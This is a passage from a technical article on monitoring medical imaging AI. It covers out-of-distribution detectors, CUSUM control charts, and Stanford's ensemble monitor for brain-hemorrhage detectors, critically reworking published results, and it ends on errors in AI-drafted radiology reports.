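The team also tried cosine similarity, which compares the direction of the scan's vector with that of the average vector. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This method generally worked better than Mahalanobis distance on the X-rays.

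Measuring distance in feature space is an older idea. *FRODO* (2019) used Mahalanobis distance to reject side views and images of other body parts sent to a model for frontal chest X-rays. That method needs the monitored model's internal features, which a hospital can't access in a black-box product. Zamzmi and colleagues train a separate network to extract features, so their monitor can run beside any product. But the distance then measures how much a scan differs from the reference scans the hospital chose. If the vendor trained its model on different scans, the monitor may flag scans that resemble the training data or miss scans that don't.

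### How well it separated the scans

In this table, sensitivity is the share of unusual scans that the monitor flagged, and specificity is the share of ordinary scans that it did not flag. Neither measures errors by a diagnostic AI, which the team did not test.

| Ordinary scans | Unusual scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices across the body | CT slices in the two other directions | 0.98 | 0.85 to 0.88 |
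| Adults' chest X-rays | CT, MRI, ultrasound, bone X-rays | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Adults' chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 0.854 | 0.851 |
| Chest X-rays from a US collection | Chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital | 0.852 | 0.826 |

The CT specificity is given as a range because the paper's text and tables report different values. The CT result is the least informative about how well the method detects unexpected scans, because the images were only 28 × 28 pixels and the team trained the feature network on labelled examples of the wrong views it was supposed to detect. For the X-rays, the team trained the network with only the labels "healthy" and "abnormal", which is closer to what a hospital would face.

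Specificity concerns only the ordinary scans, so it should not depend on which unusual ones are tested. But specificity for adults' X-rays is 0.991 in one row and 0.851 in the next, so the features, the threshold or the adult images must have differed between the tests.

The difference matters a lot in practice. If 4 of a day's 100 X-rays are of children, the monitor flags 3 or 4 of them and about 14 of the adult X-rays, so about one flag in five is for a child's X-ray. If the 4 unusual images are instead a different type of scan, such as ultrasound, the monitor flags nearly all of them and about one adult X-ray.

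### Confidence and reconstruction error

A cheaper check is to ask how confident the monitored model is. A classifier computes a raw score aᵢ (a logit) for each possible answer, and the **softmax** formula turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σ exp(aⱼ).

The monitor flags a scan if the model's highest probability is low. With scores of 5 for "bleed" and 1 for "no bleed", the model gives "bleed" a probability of 98%.

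The probabilities must add up to 1 over the answers the model can give, and "this isn't a head" is not one of them. If an unfamiliar scan doubles both scores, to 10 and 2, confidence rises to 99.97%. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict cancer survival, grouped CT scans by exposure time and X-ray tube current and found a similar pattern, with unfamiliar scans tending to produce larger logits than familiar ones. A monitor can still use this pattern if someone knows in advance that unfamiliar scans raise confidence.

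*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in surgical video. The classifier was on average 79% confident when it labelled an instrument a "grasper" in familiar gallbladder operations. On robotic instruments in pig kidney operations, which it had never seen, its average confidence in that label was 94%. It labelled the robotic instruments as graspers because their features lay near those of the grasper.

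**Reconstruction error** is the average squared difference between a scan and an autoencoder's copy of it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. (This is unrelated to the scanner's own reconstruction.) An autoencoder trained only on ordinary scans should rebuild an unusual one badly, so the monitor flags scans with a large error.

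Checking a scan by its average reconstruction error can fail in two ways. A network that has learned general rules for edges and textures may rebuild an unfamiliar scan with little error. Averaging over the whole image also hides small lesions. A lesion of 10 × 10 pixels covers 0.15% of a 256 × 256 image, so even if the error there is ten times the usual level, the average rises by only 1.4%. Ordinary differences between patients can easily change the average by more than that.

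Zamzmi and colleagues also trained an autoencoder, but they measured distances between its compressed features instead of its reconstruction error. Their method flagged 91% of the images that weren't chest X-rays but only 1.4% of the CT slices with the wrong orientation. A network trained without labels may not capture the property the hospital cares about.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) tests a scan without rebuilding it. The method adds noise to the scan in five steps and checks whether a diffusion model responds as it does to familiar scans. This worked best when the diffusion model had trained on a large, uniform medical dataset. The method gives one score for the whole image, which would not show a radiologist where to look.

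### Control charts for the daily stream

A few unusual scans may not matter individually but may together show that something in the hospital has changed. Control charts, long used in factories to monitor production, plot a summary number over time with limits around its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes their purpose as distinguishing common-cause variation, the ordinary ups and downs of a process, from special-cause variation, which has a specific source that should be found.

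The simplest chart plots each day's average distance and raises an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations from normal. This is good at catching a sudden jump, but it forgets everything from one day to the next. A **CUSUM** (cumulative sum) chart carries small deviations forward:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) > h.

Here z(t) is the day's deviation from normal in standard deviations. Subtracting the allowance k, usually 0.5, each day keeps ordinary noise from building up. A second sum with the sign of z reversed catches shifts in the other direction.

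| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z(t) | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| S(t), k = 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.3 |

No day comes near three standard deviations, but with h = 4 the CUSUM chart raises an alarm on day 7.

The threshold h sets the trade between false alarms and delay. The usual measure is the average run length, the average number of periods until an alarm. These are the textbook values for two-sided charts, with one period per day:

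| Chart | Days between false alarms | Days to catch a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Single day beyond three standard deviations | 370 | 44 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | 168 | 8 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 10 |

The CUSUM values follow from a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. Let b = h + 1.166. For k = 0.5, the time between false alarms is about eᵇ − b − 1, and the time to catch the shift is about 2(b − 1 + e⁻ᵇ). This gives 169 and 8.3 days for h = 4, and 469 and 10.3 days for h = 5. The time between false alarms grows exponentially with h while the delay grows linearly, so raising h from 4 to 5 nearly triples the time between false alarms but adds only two days of delay.

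The formulas assume that days are independent, that z follows a bell curve and that the hospital knows its normal mean. A weekend with mostly emergency patients violates the first two assumptions. The table is for one chart, and a hospital that runs ten independent charts at h = 4 should expect a false alarm about every 17 days. These figures include only false alarms that occur when the stream hasn't changed. A real change in the scans that doesn't affect the AI's accuracy also causes false alarms, and no choice of h prevents them.

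Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days of 100 images each. In the CT simulation, 0–1% of slices were in the wrong direction during the first month and 3–5% in the second. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. The three-standard-deviation chart flagged day 34, but after that the values mostly stayed just inside its limits. In the chest X-ray simulation, the share of other images rose from 0–1% to 2–4%, and CUSUM raised an alarm on the day of the change.

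CUSUM's lead may come partly from how the team set the other chart's limits. According to the paper, those limits were based on the spread of individual training images. An average of 100 independent images varies only a tenth as much as a single image, so limits that wide would be far too loose for daily averages.

The alarms came quickly because most of the added images were very unusual. Suppose 4 of a day's 100 scans lie ten standard deviations from normal. They move the daily average by 0.4, which is four times its usual spread of 0.1, and a CUSUM chart with h = 4 detects this shift in a day or two. If the 4 scans lie only one standard deviation from normal, the average moves by 0.04, or 0.4 times its usual spread, and the general form of the same approximation gives a delay of about 39 days.

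The simulation also provides little evidence about false alarms. An earlier version of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), varied k from 0.10 to 0.75 in the CT simulation. The delay went from 2 days to 4, and there were no false alarms at any setting. But a false alarm could occur on only 30 days, and a chart that averages one every 168 days would have none in a 30-day period more than 80% of the time. When the team mixed in children's X-rays, CUSUM did raise alarms before the change. The team suggests that the older teenagers in that collection look much like adults.

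When an alarm is correct, someone still has to find the cause. Zamzmi and colleagues warn against attributing the alarm on the children's X-rays to the patients' age, since the hospital and equipment also differed.

Control charts have also been applied to real patient data. In *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025) logged an AI's organ outlines for radiotherapy alongside the outlines the clinic used. Their charts included Nelson rules, which raise alarms for patterns such as a long run on one side of the mean. In six months the charts found 93 outliers, 16 shifts and one gradual drift, or about four signals a week to investigate. This method checks the AI's outputs rather than the input scans, and it needs a clinician's outline for comparison.

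### Wrong body parts and small lesions

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detection methods on 14 datasets from brain scans, microscopy and surgical video. For the brain scans, the monitored model distinguished healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease using T1-weighted MRI, a common type of brain image. The table gives the AUROC for separating unusual scans from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

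| Method | Other MRI type or scanner | Stroke, tumor, or CT of the head | Heart or abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Softmax confidence did worse than random guessing at detecting scans from a different MRI type or scanner, because the model was more confident on those scans. Detection based on distances looks nearly perfect, even for scans with strokes and tumors.

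Much of the detectors' success with the stroke and tumor scans may come from recognising where a scan was made rather than the disease, because the healthy scans came from other collections. Gutbrod and colleagues could check this in the microscopy data. The many-layer method separated cells almost perfectly when the species, scanner and laboratory had all changed, but did much worse when only the type of cell differed. They conclude that the method mainly detects changes in how the images were made, and they call its results potentially misleading. The method also had an advantage in tuning, because it uses examples of unusual images to set the weight of each layer.

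The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports the same pattern: Mahalanobis distance detects a change of setting well but a new disease poorly. A better test keeps the source of the images fixed. *CLASP* (2026) does this for chest X-rays. Its ordinary images, which show normal lungs or pneumonia, and its subtle anomalies, which show other findings, all come from the NIH collection. The benchmark removes duplicates so that no image counts as both ordinary and anomalous. However, *CLASP*'s brain test compares scans of healthy people from one collection with scans of tumor patients from another.

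*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examines whether a hospital needs deep learning at all to stop a chest X-ray from reaching a model for photographs of the retina. Even differences this large aren't always easy to detect. In the surgical videos, one-layer Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.76 for abdominal operations with unfamiliar instruments, but 0.51, practically guessing, for bowel polyps and eye operations, which differ more from the training data. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) added even more extreme images to several benchmarks because some detectors have trouble with those too.

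Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, added artificial objects to medical images and found that the best layer of the network for detecting them changed with the type of anomaly. A hospital that tunes its monitor to detect scans from the wrong scanner may therefore make it worse at detecting other types of anomaly.

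### Unusual scans that the model reads correctly

All these scores measure how well a monitor finds unusual scans, but a hospital wants to find the scans the model misreads. Suppose a model misreads 18 of 900 ordinary scans (2%) and 6 of 100 scans from a new scanner (6%). A monitor that identifies the new scanner's images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, flags all 100 of them. It catches 6 of the 24 errors, and its other 94 flags are false alarms. If the 100 scans were instead of the wrong body part and the model misread them all, the same monitor would catch 100 of 118 errors with no false alarms.

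How well distance predicts error thus depends on how badly the model handles unusual scans. In *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) checked both. They trained a network to outline Covid-19 damage on 160 chest CTs and tested it on 39 scans from the same collection and 70 from two others. Their monitor used Mahalanobis distance on features from the middle of the network, and they set the threshold so that 95% of the training scans fell below it.

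The distance method let 4% of the scans from other collections pass as ordinary, while softmax confidence let 84% pass. Their AUROCs were 0.96 and 0.61, respectively. In one scan, the network had marked several healthy regions as diseased. Only the distance method flagged this scan, and González and colleagues think that even trained radiologists might not notice the error straight away.

The team then compared the distances with the outlines' Dice scores. The Dice score measures quality as twice the overlap between the AI's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of their sizes. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and the team counted anything below 0.6 as poor. The distance method flagged the poor outlines in the other two collections, but it also flagged many good ones there. It missed poor outlines in the original collection, where the lesions were small or unlike those in training.

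Two further results weaken the link between distance and error. The team collected 50 Covid-19 scans and 50 scans of patients with other lung conditions from their own hospital. The network did much worse on the second group, yet the monitor flagged 86% of the first and 82% of the second. It detected that the scans came from a new hospital but not which ones the network could handle. The team also added artificial flaws such as noise and ghosting to ordinary scans. The monitor let 45% of these pass, including some whose flaws were weak but still spoiled the outline.

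The threshold was set to flag 5% of training scans, but the reported detection error implies that it flagged about 14% of ordinary test scans. With a different network design, one version of the monitor flagged about 74% of these test scans despite a respectable AUROC of 0.84. A hospital should therefore set the threshold using its own recent scans that were not used to train the model.

Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) raise a general objection to input checks in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*. When a model moves to a new hospital, every scan is technically out-of-distribution, but only some of the outputs fail. They propose judging a monitor by the errors that remain after it rejects the scans with the lowest confidence scores.

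They give an example with four outlines whose errors (1 minus the Dice score) are 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72. Suppose a hospital accepts them one at a time, starting with the one the monitor rates most reliable. If the monitor ranks them correctly, the average error among accepted outlines is 0.10 after the first, then 0.30, 0.43 and 0.51. The mean of these four averages is 0.33. Swapping the two worst outlines barely changes that mean, but swapping the two best raises it to 0.43, because the hospital now accepts the outline with an error of 0.50 first. A rank correlation would fall by the same amount for either swap.

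Zenk and colleagues used this measure to compare González's distance method with several others on six sets of scans, including the same Covid-19 data. The method that consistently did best compares the outlines that five separately trained networks draw of the same scan, rather than checking whether the scan is unusual. It averages the Dice scores between all pairs of outlines, and a low average marks the result as unreliable. The five networks can still make the same mistake, as the MRI reconstruction networks did. A hospital can't train five copies of a product it bought, so to use this approach it would need other models that do the same job.

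## A second opinion on every scan: Stanford's monitor for brain-hemorrhage AI

A hospital that wants to check its bleed detector against other models must first find or build them. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), a monitor for which a Stanford group built five networks. EMM runs on each head CT alongside the commercial detector and reports how many of the five networks gave the same result as the detector. The paper appeared as a preprint in May 2025 and in npj Digital Medicine that October.

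EMM needs only the scan and the detector's yes-or-no output, so it works with black-box products. It can alert the radiologist while they are still reading the scan.

### Five votes, three levels of confidence

Fang and colleagues trained the networks on 18,370 head CTs from a public collection made for a 2019 competition of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). About 41% of these scans showed a hemorrhage. The networks come from two families of design, ResNet and DenseNet, and differ in depth. Each one processes a scan in overlapping blocks of 30 slices, averages its hemorrhage probability over the blocks and gives a yes or no. The monitor then counts how many of the five answers match the detector's and assigns a confidence level:

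| Networks that agree with the detector | Detector says "bleed" | Detector says "no bleed" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Increased confidence | Increased confidence |
| 3 or 4 | Similar confidence | Similar confidence |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased confidence | Similar confidence |
| 0 | Decreased confidence | Decreased confidence |

The radiologist sees the levels as green, yellow and red. Red is the flag, and it means the radiologist should set the detector's answer aside and read the scan as usual. Yellow means the radiologist should trust the answer about as much as they would without a monitor.

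The rule is much stricter for negative answers. A negative answer gets a flag only when all five networks find a bleed, so if the detector finds none and four of the networks do, the scan stays yellow. Most negative answers are right, so a looser rule would mostly flag correct ones. When Fang and colleagues tried flagging negative answers whenever two or fewer networks agreed with them, the number of unnecessary reviews rose.

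The researchers set the thresholds using radiologists' feedback and the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement. They don't mention in the preprint using a separate set of scans for this step, so the results may look somewhat better than they would at another hospital.

### Where the detector's 592 errors went

The team tested EMM on 2,919 head CTs from Stanford, of which 1,315 showed a hemorrhage. The monitored model was an FDA-cleared product not named in the preprint. "Partial" agreement here includes scans on which none of the five networks agreed.

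| Detector's answer | Right, full agreement | Right, partial agreement | Wrong, partial agreement | Wrong, full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bleed" | 632 | 151 | 39 | 21 |
| "No bleed" | 847 | 697 | 415 | 117 |
| All | 1,479 | 848 | 454 | 138 |

The preprint labels the two rows "ICH positive" and "ICH negative" (ICH is intracranial hemorrhage) without specifying whether the labels refer to the patient's condition or the detector's answer. They must refer to the detector's answer, because only that reading matches the 1,315 patients who had a hemorrhage. On that reading, the detector found 632 + 151 = 783 hemorrhages and missed 415 + 117 = 532, for a total of 1,315. If the labels referred to the patient's condition, only 843 patients would have had a hemorrhage.

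Fang and colleagues stress that EMM fully agreed with a wrong answer in only 4% of studies (138 of 2,919 is 4.7%). Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* also calls this a small minority. But the detector was right in most of those studies. It was wrong in 592, and all five of EMM's networks agreed with it in 138 of those, or 23%. They agreed with 117 of the 532 missed hemorrhages (22%) and 21 of the 60 false alarms (35%). The last three percentages are calculated from the preprint's counts and don't appear in it.

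Nor did EMM flag all of the other 454 errors, since many of them landed in yellow. The preprint gives no count of flagged errors, but its accuracy gains imply one, by a calculation set out below. For the missed hemorrhages the split is roughly this:

| Monitor's signal on a missed hemorrhage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Green (all five networks also said "no bleed") | 117 | 22% |
| Yellow | about 315 | 59% |
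| Red (flag) | about 100 | 19% |

At these thresholds, the monitor flagged about 19% of missed hemorrhages and gave a green light to slightly more. That is hard to reconcile with the preprint's claim that EMM "reliably identified cases of low confidence".

By the same counts, the detector found only 60% of the hemorrhages in these scans, though it correctly cleared 96% of the scans without one. The review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* pooled 51 studies and reported corresponding rates of 94.5% and 95.3%. Either this product is unusually weak at finding bleeds or Stanford's test scans were unusually hard, and the preprint doesn't discuss which. Either would matter to a hospital hoping for the same results from EMM, because a detector that makes many errors gives the monitor more of them to catch.

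### What the flags gained and what they cost

Nearly half the test scans showed a hemorrhage, which is far more than most hospital departments see. The team therefore resampled the scans to imitate a prevalence of 30%, 15% and 5%. At each level they compared two percentages:

| Prevalence | "Bleed": accuracy gain | "Bleed": false alarms | "No bleed": accuracy gain | "No bleed": false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
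| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Carey's press article on the journal version, *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, reports matching headline figures of a gain of up to 38.57% for positive answers and false alarms below 1%.

Fang and colleagues conclude that flags on positive answers are worthwhile at every prevalence and that flags on negative answers are clearly worthwhile only at 30%. They write that false alarms did not exceed the gains at the two lower levels, but this can't be right at 5%, where false alarms (1.4%) were more than three times the gains (0.41%). Stanford HAI's policy brief, written by members of the same team, warns instead that false alarms often outweigh the improvement at low prevalence.

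Either way, the comparison is between two different kinds of percentage. The gain is the rise in accuracy after the flagged scans have had a second look, divided by the accuracy before. David Larson, one of the senior authors, told Carey that accuracy here essentially means the share of "bleed" answers that are right (the positive predictive value) and the equivalent share for "no bleed" answers. The false-alarm rate is a share of scans. The preprint doesn't specify which scans, but its numbers make sense only if the rate is a share of all of them. Resampling shouldn't change the chance that a given correct answer gets a flag, and on this reading that chance is about 5% for correct "bleed" answers at each of the three prevalences. If the rate were a share of "bleed" answers only, the chance would fall from 1% to 0.3% across the three.

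It is easier to judge the trade in numbers of scans. Take 1,000 scans at 15% prevalence. The detector correctly answers "no bleed" on about 818 of them and misses 61 hemorrhages. A relative gain of 1.4% on 818 correct answers is about 11 more correct answers, so the flags catch 11 missed hemorrhages. False alarms on 1.3% of 1,000 scans make 13. The same arithmetic fills in the rest:

| Per 1,000 scans | "Bleed": errors flagged | "Bleed": false alarms | "No bleed": missed hemorrhages flagged | "No bleed": false alarms |
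|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% prevalence | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% prevalence | 10 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% prevalence | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

Negative answers at 15%, which looked like a near tie, come to 24 second looks for 11 missed hemorrhages, and many radiologists would probably accept that. Positive answers at 30%, where the benefit seemed to be five times the downside, produced slightly more false alarms than caught errors. Over both kinds of answer, half to three fifths of the flags are correct, which is good for a monitor of this type, but the monitor flags only between a fifth and just over a quarter of the detector's errors.

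The 38% gain, the most widely repeated figure, is large mostly because so few of the detector's "bleed" results were correct to begin with. At 5% prevalence, the detector flags a bleed on about 65 of 1,000 scans and is right on 30 of them, or 46%. Correcting 11 errors raises that to 41 of 65, or 63%, a relative gain of 38%. Stanford Medicine presents this as an improvement "for images containing an intracranial hemorrhage", but none of the 11 corrected scans contained one. The much smaller figures for "no bleed" results are the relevant ones for finding bleeds that the detector missed.

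Stanford Medicine and Carey both treat 30% as the emergency department's prevalence. But the preprint's methods section reports that among 8,935 studies at Stanford in the second half of 2024, 34.77% of inpatient scans, 9.09% of outpatient scans and 6.52% of emergency scans showed a hemorrhage. If those figures are right, the emergency department belongs near the bottom row, where a flag on a negative answer is correct about one time in five. A hospital would need to know its own prevalence before choosing thresholds.

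It would also need to know its detector's error rate. Suppose the detector performed as well as the pooled studies suggest and EMM still flagged 19% of its misses. At 5% prevalence, the detector would miss about 3 hemorrhages in every 1,000 scans. EMM would flag about one of these misses in every 2,000 scans, and would raise 14 false alarms in every 1,000. Only about one in 28 of its flags on negative results would be correct. Even that is probably optimistic, because the hemorrhages that a good detector misses are likely to be the hard ones.

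All of these gains depend on the assumption that the radiologist reads every flagged scan correctly. Fang and colleagues state this openly, and the assumption is common. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, also used an idealized radiologist when they assessed how people and bleed detectors would perform together. Real radiologists may overlook a subtle bleed a second time, and repeated false alarms can change how they respond to the next flag. The assumption can also make the monitor look more useful than it is, because a radiologist reads every head CT anyway and would have seen some of the hemorrhages the detector missed, even without a flag. The accuracy gain counts corrections of the detector, so it doesn't show how many patients would have received a different diagnosis.

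### Why six models can be wrong together

Agreement among six models is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent opinions, because some scans are hard for all the models and they tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 90% of hemorrhages are easy to spot and any model misses 5% of them. The other 10% are thin or faint, and any model misses 90% of those. Each model then misses 13.5% of all hemorrhages. If the models' mistakes were independent, the chance that all five networks would miss a bleed the detector had missed would be 0.135⁵, or about 1 in 22,000. But two thirds of the detector's misses are hard cases, and all five networks miss 59% of those (0.9⁵). The monitor therefore shows full agreement with the detector on about 39% of the detector's misses.

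The monitor in this example does catch mistakes on easy scans. All five networks find an easy bleed 77% of the time, so if the detector misses one, the monitor will usually flag the scan. Adding more networks helps only a little with the hard cases. With ten networks instead of five, the monitor would still agree with the detector on 23% of its misses.

Fang and colleagues found that errors with full agreement mostly involved extremely subtle hemorrhages or harmless features that strongly resembled one. They also had radiologists annotate 281 scans in detail and ran a Shapley analysis to estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction of full agreement. In patients with a hemorrhage, the volume of the bleed mattered most. Larger bleeds produced more agreement, so full agreement was most likely for the bleeds that a radiologist is least likely to overlook. In patients without a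 hemorrhage, the main factors were brain volume, age and the rotation of the head in the image.

Training can also introduce shared errors. If a collection contains few thin bleeds along the skull, every network trained on it will be poor at finding them. If the people who labelled the scans missed some of these bleeds, the networks will learn to classify such scans as normal. EMM's five networks have related designs, were first trained on the same everyday photographs (ImageNet), and then learned from the same scans. The vendor of the commercial detector hasn't disclosed its training data, so it's unknown whether the detector also learned from the RSNA collection, though the collection's license allows only academic and non-commercial use.

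In a second test, the team controlled the training of both models. They retrained an open-source detector that had come second in the RSNA competition on half of the collection, and trained EMM on the other half. They report similar trade-offs between gains and false alarms. The two halves contain different patients but share the same sources and labelling process, so the models are less independent than they might seem.

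How much should a green light reassure, then? When the detector was right to say "no bleed", all five networks agreed 55% of the time (847 of 1,544). When it was wrong, they agreed 22% of the time. Full agreement therefore cuts the odds of a missed hemorrhage to about 0.4 of what they were. A flag is much more informative. It appeared on about 19% of the wrong negative answers and 1.6% of the right ones, which multiplies the odds by about 12. In terms of probability:

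| Chance that "no bleed" is wrong | Before EMM | After green | After red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% prevalence | 15% | 7% | about 68% |
| 5% prevalence | 2.2% | 0.9% | about 21% |

A green light is useful evidence. At 5% prevalence, fewer than one in a hundred scans that the AI calls negative and the monitor marks green contain a hemorrhage. But a radiologist who treats green as proof and looks less carefully could do more harm than the monitor does good. In 1,000 scans at this prevalence, about 4 of the hemorrhages the AI misses get a flag and about 4 get a green light. Fang and colleagues are particularly concerned about cases where the models all agree and are all wrong, because the agreement could give clinicians false confidence. A hospital could avoid part of the problem by showing only the red flags, but it would then lose any time that green lights might save.

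They propose to fix this by training EMM on artificial scans of difficult cases, such as faint bleeds and look-alikes. That could help if the networks have seen too few of these cases, but not where the image has too little contrast to tell blood from bone.

Adding ordinary training data seems to help only up to a point. According to the preprint, returns diminish beyond roughly 10,000 scans, while Stanford HAI says the gains level off after about a quarter of the collection, or some 4,600 scans. Error detection also improved as the number of networks rose from one to four or five. At 5% prevalence, though, small networks trained on 918 scans did better than large ones trained on the full collection. Fang and colleagues suspect that the large networks had adapted too closely to a collection in which 41% of patients were bleeding.

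All this makes EMM easier to copy than it first appears, but a hospital still needs labelled scans for every task it wants to monitor. Stanford HAI also reports that EMM's performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because some groups were scarce in the training data or differed from the patients in the test. A hospital would have to check for similar differences among its own patients.

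A hospital could instead buy a second commercial bleed detector to check the first. Järlevi and colleagues ran three such products on 4,027 consecutive head CTs from a Swedish emergency hospital. With similar data, a hospital could count how often two products miss the same hemorrhage before relying on one to check the other.

### Agreement over a month instead of a scan

Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track the level of agreement over days or months, since a change might mean that the detector's performance had shifted. In *New Epochs in AI Supervision* (2023), Venugopal, Gupta and two colleagues, all at the New Delhi company CARPL.ai, had already tried something similar with products from different vendors. Their measure, **predictive divergence**, compares the monitored model with two supplementary models that do the same job.

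The comparison is between whole distributions of scores. Let P be the distribution of one model's scores over a month, Q that of another, and M the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M).

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For example, if one model gives a high score to 10% of X-rays and another to 50%, the divergence is about 0.10 with natural logarithms.

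The formula uses only the distributions, so it gives no information about a particular patient. If two models each label 50 of 100 X-rays abnormal, but never the same ones, their divergence is zero even though they disagree about every patient. EMM would show the disagreement on the first scan.

Venugopal and colleagues tested the measure on 3,993 chest X-rays from one imaging clinic, using three commercial models that detect consolidation, a region of lung filled with fluid or other material instead of air. They monitored one of the models, AI1, and allowed a divergence of up to 0.20.

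| Period | AI1 and AI2 | AI1 and AI3 | AI2 and AI3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2019 | 0.116 | 0.547 | 0.590 |
| May 2020 | 0.112 | 0.515 | 0.568 |
| June 2020 | 0.272 | 0.173 | 0.228 |

In June 2020, during the clinic's first wave of Covid-19, AI1 and AI2 moved apart and crossed the limit. At the same time, AI1 and AI3 moved much closer together. Under this method, that would normally indicate better accuracy, but Venugopal and colleagues think it was spurious. AI3 had probably been reporting consolidation in too many healthy lungs. When the pandemic brought in many patients who did have consolidation, the other models' scores shifted towards AI3's, although AI3 was no better than before.

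A second measure in the same study compares each model's scores with its own scores from the month before. In June this measure jumped to between 0.435 and 0.505 for all three models, after staying below 0.2 in every earlier month. When three unrelated products shift at once, a change in the patients is a more likely cause than a fault in one product. But the study had no reference standard, so nobody can say whether AI1 had become less accurate or the alarm was false.

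Cost is another obstacle, since vendors charge for each scan and two supplementary products add two fees per patient. A hospital could perhaps run them on only a sample of scans to track a monthly distribution, but monitoring individual patients requires running them on every scan.

### Looking only for missed bleeds

The Stanford group has since tried a different design, aimed at the error that EMM catches least often. Camila Gonzalez, a co-author of the EMM paper, presented it at a radiology conference in December 2025, and Carey, in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*, previewed the session. It replaces the five bleed detectors with one foundation model and works like this:

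1. The team collected 4,648 head CTs and had a language model extract the hemorrhage findings from the radiologists' reports. They checked these findings against labels made by hand.
2. They retrained an existing model that links images with text, using the scans and their reports.
3. This model turns each new scan into a list of numbers, as the input monitors for unusual scans do.
4. The monitor computes the average cosine distance between the new scan and training scans that had no hemorrhage and on which the commercial detector had found none.
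5. If the detector says "no bleed" but the distance is large, the scan may contain a missed hemorrhage.

The new monitor doesn't need hand-made labels for all its training scans, a requirement that was one of EMM's main drawbacks. It also doesn't need a report for the scan it is checking. The same foundation model could in principle serve several products.

The commercial detector in this test found 64% of the 567 hemorrhages and missed 206. Adding the monitor raised the share found to 75% at one threshold and 81% at another. That works out to recovering about 31% or 48% of the misses, compared with 19% for EMM.

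The higher share isn't enough to call it better. Carey says false positives rose moderately but gives no figure, and a looser threshold alone could explain the difference. The test scans may also have been easier than those in the EMM study. A fair comparison would require running both monitors on the same patients, with each set to raise the same number of false alarms.

The new design may avoid some of the errors that bleed detectors share, because it measures how far a scan is from normal ones and doesn't have to recognize blood. But like other distance measures, it could raise a false alarm over a tumor or the effects of an old operation, and it could miss a thin bleed that barely changes the image.

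There appear to be no published results from live use of either monitor as of early October 2026. In January 2026 Radiology Partners, a large US radiology practice, announced a partnership with the Stanford lab that is to include continuous monitoring in working clinics, but the announcement contains no data. A live study could count the hemorrhages that a radiologist reported only because of a flag, a number missing from all the retrospective work.

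## AI-drafted reports and imaging agents: flagging unsupported statements

A bleed detector gives one answer per scan, but a model that drafts a report makes many statements, and each can be wrong on its own.

A **vision-language model** usually drafts the report. One network turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model uses these numbers and an instruction to write the report one word at a time. At each step, the language model computes a probability for every possible next word, given the image and the words so far. It learned those probabilities from old scans and their reports, so it can write a sentence that is common in reports but has no basis in the patient's scan.

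An **imaging agent** is a language model that can choose and run other software tools before writing. *CXReasonAgent* (2026), for example, calls a measurement tool when a user asks for the ratio of heart width to chest width. Other agents outline organs, look up an earlier scan, align it with the new one and report what has changed.

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of a faulty draft report. A model called RaDialog wrote that the patient had a fractured left sixth rib, but the radiologist's report on the same X-ray described the bones as intact. The draft also left out a small area of consolidation in the left upper lobe that the radiologist thought might be pneumonia, but mentioned an abnormality in both lower lungs.

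- **Invented finding:** the draft reports something that isn't there, such as the fracture.
- **Omitted finding:** the draft leaves out something that is there, such as the consolidation.
- **Wrong detail:** the finding is real, but the draft gives the wrong side, size, place or change since the last scan.

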